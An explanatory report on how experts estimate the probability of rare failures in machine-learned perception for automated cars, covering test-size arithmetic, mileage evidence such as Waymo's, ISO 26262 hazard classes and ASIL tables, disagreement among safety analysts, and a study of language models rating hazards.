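# Expert estimates of rare failure probabilities in machine-learned perception

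## Why experts are asked for the probability of perception failures

A self-driving car must detect a pedestrian in its lane early enough to stop. It relies on learned perception, which is software trained on data to detect, classify and locate objects from the signals of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). All such software sometimes fails, and somebody has to judge how often it will fail dangerously before the car goes on sale. A good system fails dangerously so rarely that an affordable test programme may include no such failures. Safety engineers therefore ask experts to estimate this probability from what they know of the sensors, the software and the roads.

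Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. In one example, the system has to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and measure the distance to within one metre. They write that no current perception system can do this with certainty. Intensive testing will always reveal cases that violate the requirement, and although engineers can make violations rarer, they can never rule out a violation under the next new combination of conditions.

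A demand is an occasion on which the system must respond correctly, such as an encounter with a pedestrian in the lane. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on one such occasion. In a missed detection, the pedestrian is absent from the car's model of its surroundings. In a false detection, the model contains an obstacle that does not exist, and the car may brake hard with a lorry close behind. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) also includes large errors in an object's position or speed, and wrong labels, such as a cyclist classified as a pedestrian. An unsafe failure is any of these that can lead to harm. The analyst has to decide which ones can, because that depends on what the car does with the information.

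A failure probability also applies only to a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. The BMW's domain is motorway jams below 60 km/h, so its failure probability would not apply to the same software on a street outside a school.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses probability of failure on demand for protection systems that act only when something else has become dangerous, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, and a rate of failures over time for systems that control a process continuously. Braking for a pedestrian resembles the reactor shutdown. A false obstacle can appear on an empty road, where there is no demand to brake, so a rate per hour describes it better.

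### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a system misses one pedestrian in a thousand. Nobody can predict which one, because that depends on chance differences in light, clothing and movement. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty. In practice, nobody knows the rate itself either, and it could be one in two hundred or one in a million. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Collecting data reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatory uncertainty.

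*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an expert who claims to be 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This claim involves both kinds of probability. The failure rate is the share of demands on which the system would fail in the long run, while the 80% measures how strongly the expert believes the claim, given the evidence so far. Another expert could hold a different figure about the same car without either having made an error of arithmetic. The 80% is therefore a probability for a probability. The expert's full belief is a curve over the possible failure probabilities, high where the expert thinks the true value probably lies and low elsewhere.

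Werling and colleagues give an example in which three sensors each face the same 1,000 representative pedestrian encounters and miss zero, one and two people respectively. For the sensor with no misses, the most likely failure probability is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that the sensor never fails. If the analyst treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test, the distribution after the test falls steeply from its peak at zero, with about 95% of it below 0.003. Its mean is 1/1,002, which is also the probability of a miss at the next encounter, because averaging over the distribution combines uncertainty about the sensor with chance variation between encounters. The same calculation gives 2/1,002 and 3/1,002 for the other two sensors.

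### How many encounters a test needs

If a perception system has the same probability p of failing on every encounter, and the encounters are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, the system would still get through 1,000 encounters without a failure 37% of the time, so 1,000 encounters without a failure are only weak evidence that p is lower than that.

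The usual standard is 95% confidence. The tester wants n so large that a system with failure probability p would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. Supporting a claim of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, and supporting a claim of one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the requirement for one in a million to about 4.7 million demands, and two failures raise it to 6.3 million.

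The probability that a system which passes such a test is good enough depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, which the test cannot measure. Berk and colleagues suppose that only one in five of the systems tested meets the target, and that a system which meets it passes half the time. About 30% of the systems that pass would then fall short of the target, rather than the 5% expected by someone who reads a pass as a 95% probability that the system is good enough.

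A test with three million encounters with people in the lane would also take 300 million kilometres of driving if a car had one such encounter every 100 kilometres (a rate invented for illustration). Counting camera images instead would not shorten the test, because a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds of a camera taking 30 images a second produces 90 images but only one demand. Berk and colleagues explain that errors in successive measurement cycles tend to occur together, because the same low sun, gust of rain or poorly reflecting object affects all of them. Features of a scene that expose a weakness in this way are called triggering conditions. The weather also changes the error rate over minutes and hours, so neither of the assumptions behind the 3/p rule really holds on the road. Zhao and colleagues add that developers update their vehicles during testing and move them to new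 places, so a failure-free record from last year's software in another city needs further argument before it counts as evidence for this year's software.

### From encounters to miles

Computer scientists faced this problem with aircraft long before driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that, for an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run t hours without failing has an even chance of running another t hours before its first failure. The observer would therefore have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing before giving it even odds of lasting a billion more.

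Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a first failure is over 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000. Repairing bugs along the way and extrapolating the improvement did not help either. In one of the programs they examined, the last bug that had to be removed would take 340,000 years on average to appear.

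In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They used the 2013 US crash, injury and fatality rates for human drivers as benchmarks.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
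|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate lies within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the same 3/p rule, with p measured per mile instead of per demand. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

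The assumption about fleets is now out of date. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced on 24 September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the exact figure as 271.3 million, with about 50 million more each quarter. At that pace, the fleet will have passed 275 million early in July.

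This is a lot of evidence about injuries. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer, and Waymo puts the reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse at 95%. These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. If the human benchmark is fair, crash counts have largely settled whether Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on those streets.

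It has not settled the question about deaths. The 275 million miles must include no fatal crash, whoever caused it, because the human rate includes every death on the road. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists several fatal crashes involving a Waymo, including a collision of at least five vehicles in San Francisco and the death of a motorcyclist in Arizona in 2025. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Even so, counting two such crashes would raise the requirement from 275 million to about 580 million miles.

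The miles also come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Waymo plans to expand to Toronto in 2028, but miles driven in Phoenix are poor evidence of how the cars will perform in a Canadian winter.

A crash rate depends on the whole vehicle and on other road users, so it doesn't give the probability that the vehicle's perception will fail. Of the 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, the Los Angeles Times counted 82 in which the car was standing still, and those are unlikely to have much to do with missed pedestrians. Crash reports also leave out perception failures that don't lead to a crash, such as when the software misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb.

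Waymo's 271 million miles also came after the decision to let the cars drive alone, so the company has to assess readiness for the road by a separate method. It describes its mileage figures as retrospective validation. A manufacturer with a new system has no such record when it makes that decision, and it cannot simply use Waymo's.

### Where judgement fills the gap

Safety standards do not settle how probable a perception failure is. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization matter most. ISO 26262 covers harm from hardware and software faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, from the limits of sensors and algorithms and from foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends both to components that use machine learning. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based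 Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a perception component can be free of faults in the sense of ISO 26262 and still fail to recognise an object on the road.

Werling and colleagues argue that safety standards leave a gap once the driver is allowed to look away. ISO 26262 has engineers resolve every error they identify, but perception will always make some errors. ISO 21448 suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for its components but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done so. Werling and colleagues have a reason to find gaps because they are presenting their own framework, but their criticism is specific. A team that follows all three documents would still have to produce the failure probability itself.

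Engineers first rely on judgement when they rate each hazard for severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people could avert the harm). They make these ratings long before there is a fleet to observe.

Experts also estimate inputs to risk calculations. Werling and colleagues describe an "approval trap", in which a company builds its car first and then has to drive it for years to prove it safe. To avoid this, they propose estimating the parts separately and computing the risk of the whole, using experiments, field data and expert knowledge. For the pedestrian on the motorway, the calculation needs to include how often people walk into the lane, how fast the car is going when they do, and how badly a collision would injure them. If there are no good data for one of these, an expert has to estimate it.

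The dependence between sensors may be the most important input. In the example with three sensors, the car brakes if at least two detect the pedestrian. Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis that the sensors fail independently, since they work on different physical principles, and obtain a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the combination. Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the assumption reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

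This large reduction in testing depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that heavy spray makes two sensors fail at once in one encounter in 10,000. The failure probability is then at least 10⁻⁴, roughly ten times the calculated value, and a test of 1,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version, so a failure of one makes a failure of the next more likely. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at very low failure probabilities, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Berk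 and colleagues are more hopeful about car sensors, and find empirical assessment feasible if the dependence is weak. Judging whether it is weak in heavy spray requires someone who knows the sensors.

Finally, experts are asked what they believe about the system before the test begins. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably keep an important role in safety arguments, because so much of the uncertainty is lack of knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini show that if the requirement is a median of a million hours to the first failure and the tester can run only a thousand hours of tests, the tester essentially has to believe the system meets the requirement before starting. They accept such a belief only if it has a scientific foundation. Zhao and colleagues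 suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults, and then allowing for doubts about the data. Their suggestion is mainly for the simpler safety monitors around the learned software, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional means. They wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet prove the design of the learned software itself correct.

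## Severity, exposure and controllability classes in safety standards

Engineers rate a car's hazards in a step that ISO 26262 calls hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways the car could malfunction, such as braking hard for no reason, and combine each with situations where it would be dangerous, such as a motorway with a lorry close behind. They give each combination, called a hazardous event, a class for severity, exposure and controllability. A table converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development must be.

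### The three ratings

The table below lists the classes in Part 3 of ISO 26262. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reproduces them in its assessment of automated lane centring, as does *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017). The percentages of driving time are guide values from an annex to the standard.

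| Class | Severity of the injuries | Exposure to the situation | Controllability: drivers or others who could avert the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low: less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening, survival probable | Low: a few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% |
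| 3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium: once a month or more, or 1% to 10% of driving time | Under 90% |
| 4 | (no such class) | High: almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

The classes are S0 to S3 for severity, E0 to E4 for exposure and C0 to C3 for controllability. Despite the name, a higher controllability class means the event is harder to control, and C3 is the hardest.

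For severity, the standard offers a method that uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the worst). An event belongs in S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6. Otherwise, it belongs in S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 3 or above, and in S1 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing any injury. The severity class therefore already depends on a probability, and an event with a 9% chance of killing somebody can fall into S2.

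Exposure can be rated by duration or by frequency, because some situations, such as a wet road, are easiest to describe by their share of driving time, and others, such as overtaking, by how often they happen. The choice of scale can change the class. Reversing out of a parking space is E4 by frequency because it happens on almost every drive, but it may be E2 by duration, because ten seconds of a twenty-minute journey is under 1% of the time.

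Controllability is the share of people who could prevent the harm once the vehicle has behaved incorrectly. Engineers can measure it by testing drivers in a simulator or on a test track. The formula for failure-free tests applies here too. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can prevent the harm requires 29 successes in a row, and showing 99% requires 299. The annex to the standard treats 20 successes out of 20 as adequate support for C2, although this demonstrates a controllability of only about 86% at the same confidence.

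### From three classes to one level

NHTSA reproduces the standard's table for combining the ratings:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
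| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

ASIL D has the strictest requirements and ASIL A the lightest. QM stands for quality management and means that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. An event rated S0, E0 or C0 also receives no ASIL.

Adding the three class numbers is a shortcut to the same answers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while any sum below 7 gives QM. Half of the 36 combinations give QM and only one gives D.

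Adding the class numbers works because the classes are roughly logarithmic. Each step in exposure multiplies the share of driving time by about ten, and each step in controllability multiplies the share of people who cannot cope by about ten, so the addition crudely approximates multiplying probabilities. It also treats each step in severity as a factor of ten, but nothing in the injury scale justifies counting a severe injury that the victim may not survive as ten times worse than one that the victim will probably survive.

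### What the ASIL leaves out

The ASIL contains no estimate of how likely the software is to fail. The standard defines exposure as being in a situation that would be hazardous if the failure happened at the same time, so analysts assume the failure when they rate exposure. An E4 rating for motorway driving reflects how much time cars spend on motorways, not how often a car brakes there for no reason.

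The annex to Part 3 writes this out. Risk is a function of severity, controllability and the frequency f of the hazardous event, where

f = E × λ.

Here E is exposure and λ is the rate at which the system fails. The hazard analysis deliberately leaves out λ. Engineers rate the other factors, and the worse their combined rating, the more care the standard requires in keeping λ low.

That care mostly consists of prescribed methods. For software unit tests, Khastgir and colleagues list requirements-based tests as highly recommended at every ASIL. Tests that compare the code with the model engineers produced it from are recommended at A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Deliberately injecting faults is highly recommended only at D. A company that does all of this has good reason to expect fewer faults, but it has not measured a failure probability. The standard sets numerical targets for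 random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip, at fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for ASIL B and C, but it sets no equivalent targets for software.

The ASIL also concerns only faults. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the current edition of Part 3, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, and NHTSA left perception failures and poor lighting out of its lane-centring study unless an electronic malfunction caused them. If a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun while all its parts are working, the failure therefore falls under ISO 21448, whatever ASIL the braking function has.

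A low ASIL can also hide a perception problem. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The system uses perception to identify these roads, and an error may lead drivers to let go of the wheel when they need to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis rated the same hazard S2 and C2. In the ASIL table, those ratings give QM only if exposure is E2 or lower. ISO 21448 calls for further investigation when severity and controllability are both above zero, even if the situation is rare.

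### Standards that attach numbers

ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, which does attach failure probabilities to its Safety Integrity Levels (SILs).

| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand (demands at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands or continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
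| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL is a target for the safety function, while an ASIL grades the hazard the function is meant to prevent. ISO 26262 gives no conversion between them, although trade publications often compare ASIL D to SIL 3, and such a comparison can't provide a failure probability for perception software. Even under IEC 61508, engineers calculate whether the hardware meets the numerical target and rely on prescribed methods for the software, much as they do under ISO 26262.

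European and US guidance for large aircraft sets a numerical limit for each probability term. A failure condition with major effects must be "remote", which means a probability below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", below 10⁻⁷, and a catastrophic one "extremely improbable", below 10⁻⁹.

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from aircraft systems, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, so they divided by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Littlewood and Strigini found this requirement impossible to verify by testing.

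Aviation regulators assign software a level from A to E according to the worst effect of its failure, and the level determines how thoroughly the team must develop and check it. They do not ask the team to prove 10⁻⁹ for the code. The ASIL is closer to this arrangement than to a SIL. However, an aircraft maker has an overall number that the hardware analysis must meet and the software must not undermine, while a car maker that wants such a number for perception has to derive it separately.

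### Controllability when nobody is watching

ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of the timely reactions of the people involved, including the driver, the passengers and anyone nearby, such as a pedestrian who can jump back or a driver behind who can brake. For most of the standard's history, though, the focus was on the vehicle's own driver.

The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operational design domain, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

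Werling and colleagues show how much safety depends on the driver at the lower levels of automation. If a lane-keeping system turns the wheel sharply, even a driver with both hands on it cannot control the car, so the event calls for ASIL D. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the steering force, which requires no complex perception. The remaining failure is a gentle drift out of the lane, which most drivers can correct, so it gets C1 and usually QM. The maker can then demonstrate an acceptable rate, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, by driving the car. This approach does not work at Level 3, because the driver may not be looking and the components that detect danger must keep the car safe without the driver's help.

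NHTSA rated the unexpected loss of lane centring ASIL B at Levels 1 and 2 with an attentive driver, and ASIL D at Levels 3, 4 and 5. It also considered inattentive drivers at Level 2, because there had been several reports of such misuse, and rated that case ASIL D. In one study it cites, disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while other studies suggest that a driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. The two Level 2 ratings differ by two grades because of the assumption about whether the driver is paying attention, even though the hardware and software could be identical.

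For Levels 4 and 5, NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard and chose C3 throughout, partly because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. By contrast, Khastgir and colleagues wrote rules for a driverless pod, also without a steering wheel or pedals, that allow anything from C0 to C3 depending on its speed, its braking and the time left before a collision. Under these rules, controllability means whether the vehicle can avoid the crash, rather than whether a person can. If the pod's own brakes count towards controllability, the rating is valid only if at least part of the automation still works when something has gone wrong. That may be a fair assumption for a pod with an independent emergency brake, but someone then has to show that the brake is independent.

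Analysts have nevertheless continued to apply the standard to such vehicles. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies it to an unsupervised Level 4 vehicle that guards roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

### Two analysts and one braking event

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway with a lorry behind it. A malfunction makes the car detect an obstacle that isn't there, and it brakes hard. The person in the driver's seat is reading, so avoiding a collision depends mostly on the lorry driver.

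A strict analyst rates the event S3 because a lorry running into a car can kill, E4 because the car spends more than 10% of its time on motorways, and C3 because many lorry drivers would react too late. The class numbers add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

A more lenient analyst expects the lorry to lose most of its speed before it hits, and so chooses S2. This analyst counts only the time with a lorry close behind, which is between 1% and 10% of operating time, and chooses E3. The analyst chooses C2 because they think at least nine lorry drivers in ten would brake or swerve in time. The three class numbers add up to 7, which corresponds to ASIL A.

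Two analysts can read the standard correctly and still assign different exposure classes, partly because they describe the situation differently. Each added detail makes the situation rarer and can lower its exposure class. Under ISO 26262, analysts should not divide situations so finely that the ASIL falls inappropriately, but they have to judge how fine is too fine.

The two analysts may disagree even less about the facts than their classes suggest. Suppose the strict analyst puts the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury at 11%, the share of driving time at 11% and the share of lorry drivers who fail to avoid the collision at 11%, while the lenient analyst puts all three at 9%. Multiplying the three figures gives the strict analyst a risk less than twice the lenient analyst's. But each scale has a class boundary between 9% and 11%, so the strict analyst assigns S3, E4 and C3, the lenient analyst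 assigns S2, E3 and C2, and their ratings end up three grades apart.

ASIL D comes with a hardware failure target of 10⁻⁸ per hour and the full set of recommended tests, while ASIL A has no hardware target. Khastgir and colleagues write that the industry is always under pressure to reach lower ASILs because they keep development costs down, and that this pressure can bias the ratings.

### How far analysts agree

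The experiment by Khastgir and colleagues remains the most direct evidence on car engineers. All twelve participants had experience of automotive safety assessment, and eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in technical committee discussions on ISO 26262. Working in three groups of four, they rated two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking unintentionally.

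Each group rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds and had to agree on its ratings. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept a moderator at each table throughout. Before the third round, they handed out rules for choosing severity and controllability from factors such as speed, type of obstacle and time to collision.

| Round | Rules provided | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
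|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings, up to two grades apart | Three different ratings, up to two grades apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two grades apart | All A |

In the second round, two groups of specialists thought hitting a pedestrian required ASIL C, and a third thought ordinary quality management was enough.

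The results give only weak support to Khastgir and colleagues' conclusion that the rules show signs of improving reliability. Every group disagreed with every other in the first round that used the rules, and the controllability ratings became more spread out for both events once the rules were available. All the groups did reach ASIL A for unintended braking in the last round, but this was their fourth discussion of it, and some participants had carried arguments from one table to another. Some of the rules are also odd. With strong brakes, an obstacle less than six metres away and under a second to a collision, a pod travelling at less than 11 km/h is rated C2, while one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h is rated C1, which means easier to control.

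The organisers provided no rules for rating exposure because they were almost sure that everyone would choose E4, but for the collision with a pedestrian, exposure varied more than the other two ratings. One group explained that experts from different cultures perceive severity and exposure differently. The groups also made different assumptions about the pod, and some participants wanted more information.

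With three groups and two events, the experiment is too small to show how often analysts disagree in general. The participants also knew less about the pod than a team inside a company would know about its own product, which probably increased the spread. But the experiment shows that qualified people working from the same description can give ratings several grades apart. Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2017), in *A structured hazard analysis and risk assessment method for automotive systems*, also describe companies struggling with ambiguities in the standard.

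*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on 3,000 hazardous events from industrial projects, all involving a car that produces drive force when it should not. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each event and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But the reviewers were looking at ratings that other engineers had already made in workshops. Accepting a colleague's rating is easier than choosing one independently, so the 90% is weak evidence of how often two teams starting from scratch would agree. The figure also includes agreement on written descriptions and safety goals, not just the three classes.

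Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to test language models. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a description of each situation and three solved examples, and asked for the ratings. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which combines, for each ASIL, the share of the model's answers at that level that were right and the share of the true cases it found, then averages the results across levels. A model cannot do well on this measure by always giving the most common answer. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261, where 1 is perfect.

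The models did best on severity, with a top score of 0.514, compared with 0.318 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability. A few simple rules did better on controllability than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers rated controllability C1 and the event ASIL B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which made the event ASIL D.

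Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made dangerous underratings more common. The share of events that the engineers had rated A, B or C and the models rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For events the engineers had rated C, the highest level in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

These scores measure agreement with one set of engineers. Given the pod workshop, a departure from their ratings is not necessarily a mistake, and no second team of engineers took the same blind test for comparison. Still, the shift towards QM is too large for ordinary differences of opinion to explain, and it would be unwise to let these models rate hazards without an engineer checking each one.

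Studies in other fields have recently found similar results, though their scales measure different things. In cybersecurity, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human professionals. The models' risk ratings followed the same broad pattern across the scenarios but were consistently lower than those of the senior and specialist participants.

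*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors score the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and came within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises large differences. Agreement within one level may be good enough for a single score, but an ASIL adds three scores together, so one-level differences can add up. The two analysts of the braking event also never differed by more than one level on any score.

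The worst agreement was in a mental health study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts rated responses written by AI. For the severity of potential harm, only about 19% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest was disagreement and noise. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. They also differed systematically, because they worked from different clinical principles. Averaging their ratings would not resolve this disagreement, since the result might be a position that none of them holds. The same may be true of safety engineers who disagree about whether a driverless car can have a controllability class better than C3.

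### Objections to the classes

An ASIL table is a form of risk matrix, a grid that combines classes of likelihood and consequence into a grade. The best-known criticism of these grids is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox.

Cox first objected that a matrix has poor resolution, putting very different risks in the same cell. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher grade. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, using the grades can be worse than choosing at random. Many road hazards follow that pattern. For example, cars bump into things at parking speed far more often than they collide head-on. Finally, Cox objected that an uncertain consequence has no single correct severity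 class. An event that usually causes bruises but occasionally kills could reasonably go in more than one.

The guide values allow a partial check of the ASIL table. The risks of two events of severity S3 can be compared by multiplying the share of driving time by the share of people who cannot avert the harm. A situation that occupies 11% of driving time, and in which 11% of people fail, has a product of 1.2%. It is classed as E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. A situation that occupies 9% of driving time, and in which everyone fails, has a product of 9%. It is more than seven times as risky, but it is classed as E3 and C3, which gives the lower grade of ASIL C.

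However, the confusion is limited within severity S3, where every event rated D has a product above 1% and no event rated B or lower does. At that severity, the table can therefore mix up D with C but not with B. No similar limit holds between severities, because the standard does not say how many survivable injuries are as bad as a death. The ASIL table is better than Cox's worst cases if analysts can place each event in the right class.

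People can interpret words such as "low probability" and "normally controllable" differently. In a 1964 essay, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described an intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found a similar problem with reports on climate change. The reports defined "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but readers took it to mean a considerably higher probability. A table of definitions was not enough to correct this, but printing the numerical range beside the word in the sentence worked better.

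Aviation's practice of attaching a number to "extremely improbable" therefore has some merit. ISO 26262 does the same for exposure and controllability, but only as guidance in an annex. Numbers only clarify what the terms mean, so two analysts who both know that C2 begins at 90% may still disagree about how many lorry drivers can stop in time.

### The case for coarse classes

The classes remain in use despite these criticisms mainly because they are practical. For one lane-centring function, NHTSA considered 48 driving situations, five hazards and six combinations of automation level and driver attention, which makes up to 1,440 ratings. Asking a panel for a careful probability distribution for every quantity in each case would take years. Engineers can choose classes in a series of workshops and save the slower methods for the few quantities that matter most. Khastgir and colleagues thought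 car companies lacked the time and staff even to have a second team repeat the ratings.

Classes are also easy to audit. Each comes with a short reason, so a reviewer who disagrees with the result can see which reason is wrong. For the pedestrian or cyclist 33 metres ahead, anyone comparing the two assessments would see that they differ only on controllability and could then check the stopping distance. A single risk figure of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would be harder to dispute, because the reviewer would first have to work out which estimates went into it.

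Classes also help avoid false precision. Before a system exists, an engineer may have good grounds for thinking that most drivers could cope with a fault but none for saying 94% rather than 96%. A rating of C2 commits the engineer only to the broader claim. A precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has, and people who use it later might forget how it arose. This is a good argument for ranges but a weaker one for fixed boundaries. The analysts who estimated 9% and 11% would have lost nothing by writing those figures next to their classes, and readers would then have known that a small change in either estimate could change the ASIL.

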